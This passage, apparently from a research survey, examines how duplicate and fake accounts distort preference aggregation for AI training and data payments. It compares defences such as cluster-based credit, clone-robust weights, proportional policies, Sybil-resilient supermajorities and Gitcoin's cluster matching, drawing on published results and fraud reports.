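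Random grouping also brings back the advantage of duplicates. Suppose 60 annotators want A and 40 want B, and each random group has the same mix as the whole. Adding 21 fake B-supporters gives B a majority of 61 to 60, and p falls from 1 to 0, as it would under a headcount. If the A-supporters and B-supporters had been in separate groups, adding the 21 fakes to the B group would have left p at 1/2.

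## Merging contributors who look alike

Random grouping scatters one person's accounts, so the duplicates count in full again. A developer could instead try to group each person's accounts by merging those that look nearly identical into one contributor. MaxMin-RLHF also clusters annotators by their answers, but to find people who share preferences rather than accounts that belong to the same person.

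### Paying clusters instead of accounts

The most detailed version of this idea is in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which studies markets where people earn money for training data according to how much it improves a model.

Many such schemes use the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with the improvement they bring when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose two contributors hold data that are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Whoever joins last brings the whole improvement, so each gets 1/2. Now suppose one of them splits their data between two accounts, and the data are worth nothing unless all three accounts take part. Each account comes last in a third of the orders, so the person with two accounts gets 2/3, which is the joint-bargaining paradox in reverse.

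The example proves that no scheme can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent gains from splitting. Another credit rule, the Banzhaf value, averages what a contributor adds to every possible set of other contributors, instead of averaging over every order. In the same example, two accounts earn 1/2 between them, the same as one account, and three earn only 3/8. But Banzhaf payments don't add up to the total value of the data, and rescaling them to match that total makes splitting profitable again.

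Burnat and Davidson keep these credit rules, which belong to a family called semivalues, but change who receives the credit:

1. Compare the submitted records and link any two that appear to be the same item, for example because they have nearly identical content or a common source.
2. Put all records that are connected by links, directly or through a chain, into one cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard representative, so that ten copies of a record affect the model no more than one.
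4. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as the contributors.
5. Divide each cluster's credit among the accounts in it.

They prove that an attacker gains nothing from extra accounts under two conditions. The attack must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the attacker's accounts must together receive the same share of each cluster as a single account would. The second condition is easy to break. If an attacker and an honest contributor are in the same cluster and every account gets an equal share, the attacker can raise their share from 1/2 to 3/4 by using three accounts.

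### What the tests measured

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight contributors, who held 60 examples each. The table gives the attacker's total payment divided by what the same person would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. A value of 1 means the attack gained nothing.

| Attack | Shapley value per account | Clusters by true owner | Clusters by source record | Clusters by near-identical content |
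|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data divided among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Exact copies spread over two accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies spread over two accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering by true owner uses information a real platform wouldn't have, so that column shows the best the method could do. The other two kinds of clustering work just as well against copies because the copied records resemble each other and have the same origin. They do nothing when the attacker splits different records among the accounts, because no record in one account matches a record in another.

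Wrong links did more harm than missing ones. When Burnat and Davidson added false links between different contributors at a rate of 40%, and gave accounts in a cluster equal shares, the attacker's ratio rose to 2.46, compared with 1.71 with no defence. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the ratio only to 1.13. Dividing the credit according to the number of distinct records each account owned, instead of equally, reduced the damage from false links.

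The best similarity threshold also depended on the data. On a set of news articles, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower removed the attacker's gain from near copies, but at 0.95 the ratio was 1.78, slightly worse than without a defence. On a set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above all worked. Burnat and Davidson propose a way to estimate a safe range before deployment, but the developer has to guess what kinds of variations an attacker will submit.

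### From payments to policies

These experiments measured payments, not the behaviour of a trained model. Burnat and Davidson point out that duplicates can still influence a model trained on the raw submissions, even if the payments are fair.

In preference training, a developer could use the clusters as the parties in a Nash product. Step 5 would be unnecessary because there would be no credit to divide, but the other steps have close equivalents. In the running example, the second person's four identical accounts would form one cluster, and p would return to 1/2.

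A similar failure on divided data occurs here when someone answers different questions from each account. The developer then has no shared questions on which to compare the accounts, so each keeps its own exponent in the Nash product. Giving all annotators some of the same questions would fix this, but would use part of the annotation budget.

An attacker could also use a chain of links to merge two honest groups into one party. The linking method is equivalent to single-linkage clustering with a fixed threshold, so the bridging attack that Biggio and colleagues describe could work here.

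### Weights that fall gradually

With a threshold, a tiny change in the distance between two accounts can determine whether they count as one or two. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, instead use weights that change gradually with distance. They designed the weights mainly for benchmarks with many tests, some of which measure nearly the same thing, but the method applies to anything with a suitable measure of distance.

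Each contributor is represented by a point with a ball of radius r around it. Every location inside at least one ball carries one vote, which is split equally among the contributors within distance r. A contributor's weight is its share of all the votes.

Suppose three contributors, X, Y and Z, lie on a line and r is 1. X is far from the others, so it gets all the votes in its interval, which has length 2. Y and Z are a distance d apart, where d is less than 2, so their intervals overlap and cover a total length of 2 + d. They share the votes in that length equally. X's weight is therefore 2/(4 + d).

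| Distance between Y and Z | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that, with straight-line distance, contributors who are close together get similar weights, and moving a contributor slightly changes the weights only slightly. Adding a near copy hardly affects contributors more than 2r away from it. Calculating the weights exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of contributors grows, but sampling locations at random gives a good estimate.

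Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a rule letting a near copy change only the weight of the contributor it resembles would be unfair when contributors are close together. Suppose three contributors are close together, two of them almost exact copies, and a fourth is far away. The rule would give the distant contributor 1/2, the two copies 1/8 each and the remaining contributor 1/4, however close the three were. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own method gives each of the three about 1/6 when they are very close.

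An attacker can exploit clone-robust weights in two ways. The first is to space fake accounts at least 2r apart, so that each gets full weight, just as accounts outside a cluster threshold do. The second is to take weight from a chosen person by imitating them. Suppose X and Y are honest and far apart, and the attacker adds nine accounts that match Y on nearly every question. Y's weight falls from 1/2 to about 1/20, and the fake accounts together hold the other 9/20. If they disagree with Y on only one question, they stay close to Y but control most of Y's former weight on that question.

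Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest that their weights could limit the influence of Sybils "once detected", so the developer would still have to find the Sybils by other means.

### Duplicate answers are a different problem

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) also protects reward learning against clones, but the clones are near-identical answers, not annotators. Pooled training ranks an answer by how often it beats the others. If a dataset contains many versions of one answer, every other answer is compared with those versions repeatedly, which can change the ranking even when the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

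Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to the third changes the weights to 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.42, not far above the original 0.375, but the new answer accounts for nearly all of that. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise the method for allowing such unequal weights between near copies.

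Procaccia and colleagues tested the remedy on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. An ordinary reward model scored romance highest on average with the original data, but scored art highest once the dataset included near copies of some descriptions. The weighted method's scores were about the same with both datasets.

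The weighted method does not protect against duplicate annotators, because it receives no information about who made each comparison. With only two answers, A and B, every comparison has the same weight, so the second person's three extra accounts give B the same lead as in ordinary pooled training, apart from a small effect of the penalty that keeps scores near zero.

### Honest agreement can look like copying

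All methods that merge similar annotators face the same objection: honest people may agree exactly, and one person can make several accounts disagree.

Exact agreement is common when annotators answer few questions. Suppose any two honest annotators have a 75% chance of agreeing on each comparison, independently of their other answers. They then have about a 0.3% chance of agreeing on all of 20 comparisons. If all 1,000 annotators in a pool are honest, they form 499,500 pairs, and about 1,600 of those would match exactly. With 50 comparisons, the expected number falls below one. But people with similar values agree more than 75% of the time, and a developer who also merges near matches will merge many more honest pairs.

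Longer records therefore help, but they can't settle every case. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a limit for systems that combine reports about a fact. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports, each correct 70% of the time, both describe it as true. The probability that it is true is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if the reports are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in at least one of them.

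The same argument applies to preferences. Suppose one account prefers A and two identical accounts prefer B. Individual-level Nash should give p = 1/3 if the two B accounts belong to different people, and p = 1/2 if they belong to one person. The answers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the answers must give the same p for both. The best compromise, p = 5/12, is off by 1/12 either way. Burnat and Davidson likewise note that identical submissions can't reveal whether two accounts have the same owner.

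Merging is also harder to justify for preferences than for evidence. Ten forecasters who have all read the same credit report add little to what one of them could say. In Bara's model, m equally correlated reports are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. But when a rule is meant to give each person a say, there is no reason to discount ten people because they formed their opinions by reading the same newspaper.

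### When duplicates are made to look different

Bara also tested whether similarity reveals a common origin. A small language model read invented company memos and wrote reports estimating each company's revenue and explaining its reasoning. Each test used four of these reports, based either on the same memo or on four different ones. Bara then kept the estimates but replaced the explanations with prepared text, worded either alike or differently, and an algorithm clustered the reports by the similarity of this text.

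Changing the wording changed the average number of clusters by 1.43. Changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04, which could have been due to chance. At every similarity threshold, the algorithm either merged at least 85% of the pairs of similarly worded reports from different memos, or separated at least 85% of the pairs of differently worded reports from the same memo. Bara chose the wording to make the test difficult, so these rates don't predict how often these errors would occur in ordinary data.

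*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) simulated ten hospitals training a shared model alongside fake participants. One defence, which gave little weight to participants whose updates were too similar, worked against identical fakes even when they made up 60% of all participants.

The defence failed once the fakes varied their updates. The honest hospitals were learning from similar patients, so they now resembled one another more than the fakes did. The defence reduced the honest hospitals' weight instead, and the model's predictions became no better than chance. Checking identities kept the fakes out whatever they submitted, but it couldn't stop real hospitals from sending harmful updates. When one or two of the ten sent them, combining the identity check with a median of the updates protected the model.

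Merging can backfire in the same way under a Nash rule. Suppose ten honest annotators want A and answer alike, while one person who wants B runs five accounts and varies their answers to unrelated questions. If the developer could count people correctly, individual-level Nash would give p = 10/11, or about 0.91. With no defence against duplicates, p is 10/15, or about 0.67. If the developer merges the ten honest annotators but not the five accounts, p falls to 1/6, or about 0.17.

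A developer can reduce these errors by using evidence other than the answers. Burnat and Davidson suggest using account links, behaviour patterns, licence records and identity checks. Bara warns, however, that people may lie about where their reports came from, and that separate recorded sources may depend on the same unrecorded source.

Missing a duplicate gives an attacker extra weight, but merging honest people's accounts by mistake takes weight away from them because they agree. It would therefore be safer to investigate who owns very similar accounts, and to merge them only if other evidence connects them.

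## Counting people instead of groups

Merging similar accounts and giving every group equal weight can both reduce honest people's influence because they agree. A developer who wants people to count equally can instead give each identity the same weight and choose a rule whose result changes little when a small share of identities are fake.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Near a tie, a few fake identities can reverse the result of a utilitarian rule. For example, if 55 annotators want answer A and 45 want B, adding 11 fake identities that want B switches the policy from always answering A to always answering B. If the policy instead answers A with a probability equal to the share of identities that want it, the same attack lowers that probability only from 0.55 to 0.495.

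Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, build a training method around this idea. They treat all annotators who share a favourite reply as one group, so nobody has to draw boundaries or register groups. Let w_k be the share of annotators whose favourite is reply k, and π(k) the probability that the policy gives that reply. They set two requirements:

- Population-proportional alignment: π(k)/w_k ≥ α for every group. At α = 1, every favourite gets exactly its proportional share, and at α = 0.5 it gets at least half of that share.
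- Population-bounded manipulability: if one group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite can't exceed γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it contains everyone.

Random dictatorship, which follows one annotator drawn at random, meets both requirements perfectly, with α = 1 and γ₁ = 1. If 10% of identities are fake, they can redirect at most 10% of the policy's probability.

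If shares are exactly proportional, a group gains nothing by splitting. A group with 30% of the annotators that divides into two groups of 15% still has 30% in total. Infiltration also has less effect. In the earlier example, five infiltrators lowered the probability of A from 1/2 to zero under group-level Nash, but they would lower it only to 10/25, or 0.4, under proportional shares.

Duplicates still raise a group's measured share. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse a reward that works the same way, because each player's expected payoff is proportional to their share of the identities. In their example, the reward is worth 10, each identity costs 0.1, and a player facing three other identities can expect 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the same formula, the player does best with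 14 identities, which give them 82% of the reward.

A cost of 1.5 per identity would remove the incentive to open a second account in this example. With 99 other identities, a cost of 0.1 would be enough, because a second account adds only about one percentage point to the player's share. But the required cost rises with the value of controlling the policy. If control were worth $10,000, each identity would have to cost about $98.

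### Estimating the shares from comparisons

Pooled comparisons don't reveal how many annotators have each favourite. Kim and colleagues show this with two populations:

- In one, a third of people rank the replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B.
- In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C, and a third rank them C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each in two thirds of comparisons. But B is the favourite of a third of the people in one population and of nobody in the other. A method that uses only these win rates therefore cannot carry out random dictatorship exactly.

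The win rates do set an upper limit on each share. People whose favourite is reply i choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other reply:

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i = the minimum over j of P(i beats j).

The policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to its limit:

π(i) = u_i / (u₁ + … + u_M).

In the example, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Whichever population is the real one, every group gets at least 1/(u₁ + … + u_M) of its proportional share, or 75% here. With two replies, the limits equal the true shares and the policy is exactly proportional. With M replies, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is 10% for 20 replies.

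Kim and colleagues also prove that a group that misreports can't raise its favourite's probability above u_k/(u_k + 1 − w_k), which is never more than (1 + w_k)/2. For a group with a 20% share (w_k) and a limit of 40% (u_k), the tighter bound is one third. The bound assumes the group's size is fixed, so it doesn't cover duplicates, which increase w_k.

Estimating the shares also weakens the protection against splitting. Suppose half the annotators want A and half want B, but the replies include two nearly identical versions of A. Each of the three replies wins half of its comparisons against each other reply, so each gets a probability of 1/3, and the two versions of A together get 2/3. Random dictatorship would still give them 1/2. The developer usually chooses the replies, but a language model can easily produce several versions of one answer even if nobody plans an attack.

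### Tests on films and language models

Giving every group a share means that the majority's favourite can't always win. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β, which shifts probability towards replies with high limits by making π(i) proportional to u_i × e^(βu_i). At β = 0 the policy is unchanged. As β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the reply that beats every other reply in a majority of comparisons, if one exists.

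They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. The baselines were RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which searches for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. NLHF is named after the Nash equilibrium and doesn't use the Nash product.

RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, and NLHF's 77.1%. Both methods had an α of zero, which means at least one group's favourite had no chance of being chosen. The proportional method had an α of 0.49 and won 59.9% of the time. Raising β increased its win rate to 77.8% but reduced its α to zero. A group that misreported its preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the proportional method at β = 1.

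Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences. One task asked for a favourite colour out of ten. The other two split the annotators into groups of 80% and 20% that disagreed about how expert or how friendly a reply should be. The table compares the proportional method at β = 0 with direct preference optimization. Win rates are against the original model.

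| Task | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: α | DPO: win rate | DPO: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 61.6% | 0.088 | 85.7% | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.143 | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.501 | 84.8% | 0.379 |

With two kinds of reply, the formula should give an α of 1, so the results for expertise and style are far below the theoretical value. At an α of 0.143, a group with 20% of the annotators could get as little as 3% of the replies. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the trained model's replies and say this added noise. They present the results as initial evidence that the method can work at scale. None of the tests included duplicate identities.

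### A supermajority that allows for fakes

Some decisions can't be divided in proportion. A developer either adds a principle to a chatbot's written rules or leaves it out. For decisions of this kind, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use the status quo as an anchor and define two goals:

- Safety: fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters.
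- Liveness: genuine voters can change the status quo even if every fake voter opposes them.

Let σ be the share of voters who are fake. In the worst case for safety, all the fakes support a proposal. To be sure that most genuine voters support it too, the proposal needs the votes of more than

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

of all voters. In the worst case for liveness, all the fakes oppose the proposal, and the genuine voters have to reach this threshold alone. They make up 1 − σ of the electorate, which exceeds 1/2 + σ/2 only if σ is below one third.

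Suppose 200 of 1,000 identities are fake. A proposal then needs more than 600 votes. It still needs more than 400 of the 800 genuine voters if all the fakes support it, and more than 600 of them, or 75%, if all the fakes oppose it.

| Share of fakes | Votes needed, out of all voters | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
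| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |
| One third | over 67% | impossible |

If more than one third of voters are fake, the fakes still can't force a change, but they can block every change. The developer also has to estimate σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If the estimate is too low, the rule is no longer safe, and if it is too high, a change needs more support from genuine voters than necessary.

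This calculation assumes that every genuine voter votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and adds virtual votes for the status quo. Suppose there are 100 fakes and 900 genuine voters, 300 of whom stay away. The rule adds 400 virtual votes to the 700 votes cast, so a proposal needs more than 550 votes. Even if 100 of those are fake, over 450 are genuine, which is a majority of all 900 genuine voters. The 600 genuine voters who take part can still reach the threshold.

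Safety and liveness are compatible if and only if 3σ + 2μ < 1, where μ is the share of the whole electorate who are genuine but don't vote. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. If half the electorate stays away, no rule can guarantee both, even with no fakes. Low turnout is common. They cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible voters took part.

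The condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 if the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine voters and the electorate is large. It is then enough that fakes cast less than a third of the votes. Random selection therefore matters a great deal to a developer who wants annotators to represent a wider public. Annotators who sign up on their own initiative may differ from everyone else, so the stricter condition would apply.

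An anchor also gives an advantage to whoever set the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues that the status quo should always be an option, because organisers who leave it out have in effect vetoed it. If people vote only on new sites for a hospital, for example, they can't vote to keep it where it is. But in AI training, the status quo is usually a model or a set of principles that the developer wrote. With a 20% allowance for fakes, a change that 59% of genuine voters want fails even if there are no fakes.

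### Voting without an anchor

The supermajority rule limits what a given share of fake identities can achieve, but it doesn't remove the incentive to create them, since one extra vote can still carry a proposal over the threshold. False-name-proof rules remove that incentive but have serious drawbacks.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) studied rules that treat all options alike and under which no voter gains by voting more than once or by not voting. The rule most responsive to voters' preferences is the one described earlier, which draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. Even if everyone has the same favourite among ten options, that favourite wins only when it is one of the two drawn, which happens one time in five.

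Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can guard against even repeated, identical votes for all possible preferences while treating all options alike and never rewarding abstention. More is possible when people vote on a list of items and their view of each item doesn't depend on which others pass. One rule they describe counts each distinct ballot once and includes an item if it appears on more than half of the distinct ballots.

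Suppose 100 people support only principle P, one person supports P and Q, and one supports only Q. There are three distinct ballots, and P and Q each appear on two of them, so both pass, although only two of the 102 voters support Q. Duplicate ballots have no effect under this rule, but an attacker can still invent new ones.

Making extra votes costly allows a much more responsive rule. In Wagman and Conitzer (2008), *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, there are two options, and c is the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what a voter gains if their option wins. When both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability

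min(1, 1/2 + c × lead).

An extra vote raises this probability by at most c, so it is never worth its cost. At c = 0.15, a lead of two votes gives an 80% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes victory certain. As the electorate grows, close results become rarer, and the probability that the majority's option wins approaches 1.

The guarantee fails if several people share the cost of an extra vote that benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that withstands such coalitions, but it is much less responsive. If c is 0.1 and the larger side has at most two thirds of the voters, then in very large electorates the majority's option loses at least 40% of the time.

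High stakes make c very small. If an account costs $1 and winning is worth $10,000, an option needs a 5,000-vote lead to be certain of winning. On a paid annotation platform, the wages an account earns can cover its cost.

### Equal say for people or for groups?

Weighting groups equally gives each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. In Collective Constitutional AI, each member of the smaller opinion group had about 1.8 times the weight of each member of the larger one. In Chae and Moulin's family of weights, this inequality is present at α = 0 and disappears at α = 1.

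Suppose 90 people want answer A, 10 want B, and each side is one group. Proportional shares give answer A 90% of the time, but group-level Nash and maximin give it only 50% of the time. Under proportional shares, an attacker would have to add 80 fake B-supporters to raise B's share to 50%. For anyone who thinks people should count equally, the defence therefore does as much damage here as that attack would.

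Defenders of equal group weights point to minorities that would otherwise lose every time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. A permanent minority has no such chance. But proportional shares already give it some influence, so equal group weights need a further justification. One possible justification is that the minority has more at stake, as it might when the question is whether a chatbot should repeat slurs against its members.

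Their other argument is that annotator pools are skewed. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of a population but 80% and 20% of its annotators. Counting annotators equally gives the smaller group half the weight it should have, while weighting the groups equally gives it too much. A developer could instead use census figures to set the groups' total weights to 60% and 40%. Each annotator in the larger group would then count as 0.75 of a person and each one in the smaller group as two.

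Census weights restore equal say among the people the annotators represent. They also prevent duplicates from increasing a group's total weight, though they don't prevent infiltration. They work only for groups that a census counts, not for opinion clusters inferred from answers.

Which of these weights is right depends partly on why the developer consults annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decisions bind the developer even if it disagrees.

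If annotators are there only to apply the designers' judgement, neither people nor groups have a claim to equal weight. OpenAI treated annotators this way when it trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, favouring those who agreed with its researchers.

When annotators provide evidence about facts, the best weights give the most accurate answer. Diversity then matters more than proportional representation, because members of a group may recognise harms that outsiders miss. A developer might therefore give a small group extra weight, but wouldn't need to weight all groups equally. When annotators provide evidence about a community's beliefs, each group's weight should match its share of the community. If 10% of people find a reply offensive, equal group weights could raise the estimate to 50%.

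If annotators are treated as having authority, how to count them is a question of fairness. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose authority depends on random and representative selection. Equal weight per person is then a natural starting point, although Coyne adds that minorities are sometimes thought to deserve influence beyond their numbers. Coyne reads group-robust preference optimization as an example of the authority model because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as treating groups equitably.

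Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of questions. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, questions about offensiveness call for evidence about community standards, and political controversies call for authority. A developer who follows this advice could use census weights to measure what people find offensive and still give extra weight to a small group on the harms its members understand best.

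The right response to duplicates also depends on the annotators' role. Where annotators provide evidence, a developer can discount answers that aren't independent, as in Bara's model. Under the authority model, an answer counts because of who gave it, so a person's second account should get no weight, however sensible its answers. A developer who says that the public decided therefore needs some proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as a personhood credential, even if the voting rule can tolerate some fake accounts.

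## Group-based voting under real attack: Gitcoin and Community Notes

Gitcoin and Community Notes both give extra weight to agreement between people who differ, and both have faced real manipulation. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform that tops up donations, and Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to misleading posts. Neither trains a model on annotators, but both have published rules, real stakes and years of records, so they show how people behave when they can gain by looking different from their allies. Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, present Gitcoin's method as a framework for public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment.

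### Why splitting a donation pays

Gitcoin uses quadratic funding, a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If n donors give a project c₁, …, cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)².

Sponsors pay the match, which is the difference between F and the donors' own money. Four people who give $25 each produce (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, of which $300 is the match. One person who gives $100 produces only $100, with no match. If that person splits the $100 equally among four accounts, the project gets the $300 match. A single donor who splits a donation equally among k accounts multiplies the project's total by k.

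Gitcoin scales all the matches in a round to fit a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, so fake donors to one project reduce the matches for the others. *A Flexible Design* calls collusion and fraud the formula's central vulnerabilities and recommends identity checks, audits and large fines.

No formula based only on donations can remove the problem. Joel_m and umarkhaneth explain why in a Gitcoin forum post, *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*. If splitting a donation never helps, then combining two people's donations can never reduce a project's funding. Combining donors repeatedly leaves a single donor, who gets no match, so the original donors can't have received one either.

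### Discounting donors who resemble each other

The match can also be written as the sum of √(cᵢ × cⱼ) over ordered pairs of donors, which makes it possible to discount particular pairs.

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed multiplying the matching money each pair of donors generates by M/(M + T). M is a constant, and T is the sum of √(cᵢ × cⱼ) over all projects, which measures how much the two donors have given to the same projects. No pair can draw more than 2M in matching money, however much it gives, so k coordinated accounts can't draw more than k(k − 1)M. The limit for coordinated accounts still grows quickly with their number, from 90M for ten to 9,900M for a hundred.

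Commenters objected that people who all care about climate change would lose matching money because they agree. Buterin replied that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less.

Gitcoin later adopted connection-oriented cluster matching, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe in detail. It compares groups instead of individuals. Each project's donors form a group, and someone who supports several projects belongs partly to each group, in proportion to the amounts given. To calculate project X's match, the algorithm takes every ordered pair of groups and follows three steps:

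1. Add up what members of the first group who are not in the second gave to X, with each gift multiplied by the donor's share of membership in the first group.
2. Do the same for members of the second group who are not in the first.
3. Multiply the two sums and take the square root.

The match is the total over all pairs. Everyone who gives to X belongs to X's group, so that group adds nothing to X's match. The match depends instead on which other projects X's donors support.

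Suppose four donors each give $25 to X. The table shows X's match before Gitcoin scales it to the pool, with M set at $25. Because of that scaling, the useful comparison is between rows, not columns.

| What else the four donors support | Quadratic funding | Pairwise discount | Cluster matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $150 | $0 |
| $25 each to the same second project | $300 | $100 | $0 |
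| $25 each to one of two projects, two donors per project | $300 | $133 | $50 |
| $25 each to four different projects | $300 | $150 | $150 |

In the last row, each donor is half in X's group and half in another, so each $25 gift counts as $12.50. The four other groups form 12 ordered pairs, each of which adds $12.50.

Gitcoin's designers chose the similarity measure, and the managers of each funding round decide whether to use it, keep ordinary quadratic funding or blend the two. The designers first tried grouping donors by public records of event attendance and club membership, but these covered only about 20% of donors. Another early version grouped donors only if they had supported exactly the same projects, but fake donors could avoid being grouped together by adding small gifts to different projects.

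An early version of the formula also guaranteed that a group's match would grow only with the square root of what its members gave. The groups overlapped so much that the formula discounted nearly every donation and gave all projects almost equal funding. Miller and colleagues dropped the guarantee to fix this.

### Fake accounts before and after cluster matching

Before the change, a Gitcoin team searched for fake donors and stopped their donations from attracting matching funds. The table combines figures from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* and *GR14 Governance Brief* for rounds 11 to 15, held in 2021 and 2022. The last column gives estimates based on human checks of random samples.

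| Round | Donors flagged | Share of donors | Share of donations | Share of money donated | Estimated share of fake donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5.1% | 6.6% | not reported | 6.4% |
| 12 | 8,100 | 29.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| 13 | 2,071 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| 14 | 16,073 | 35.9% | 28.0% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 9,176 | 23.1% | 33.5% | 17.2% | not reported |

The data come from actual accounts, but a flag doesn't prove that an account was fake. In round 14, the team flagged about 62% more accounts than the estimate, partly because it had cut back on human checks. The number also depended on how aggressively the team set its detection software. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) describes this setting.

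Many of the fake donors in round 14 were "airdrop farming", or donating from several accounts in the hope that a project would later give free cryptocurrency tokens to its supporters. They weren't trying to direct the matching money, but Gitcoin points out that the effect on the match is the same. Duplicates can therefore distort a vote even when their owners don't care about the result. The same might happen if annotators opened extra accounts only to earn more.

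Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes 207 digital wallets, created at around the same time, that gave similar amounts to a project called Crypto Babes Club and nothing to any other. In round 15, investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that stood to receive about $250,000 in matching money. Removing the flagged donors from that round raised matching money by more than $1,000 for each of 68 projects and lowered it by more than $1,000 for each of 26 others.

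Gitcoin introduced the new formula in late 2023. According to Miller and colleagues, 32 of the next 38 rounds used it alone or in a blend, and these rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million distributed. Gitcoin's *GG19 Program Round Results* reports the first round in years in which the platform did not secretly remove suspected fakes. Gitcoin relied instead on the formula and on Gitcoin Passport, which checks whether a donor is likely to be a real person.

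Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the formula by simulating attacks on data from a round with about 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of its ten largest donors among up to 100 new accounts each. Even 1,000 new accounts raised a project's share of the pool by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than under ordinary quadratic funding. But accounts that split one person's donations resemble each other, so cluster matching can easily discount them. They say they tried many other strategies and warn that some they didn't try may work better.

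Further evidence comes from a live round that Giveth, another donation platform, ran with Gitcoin in October 2025. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors had to pass a Passport check, and only gifts worth more than a dollar could attract a match. Giveth still found fake donors who had passed the check, but removing them had "no practical influence" on the results after cluster matching. This is encouraging, although it covers only the fakes that Giveth's analysts recognised.

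### How donors and projects adapted

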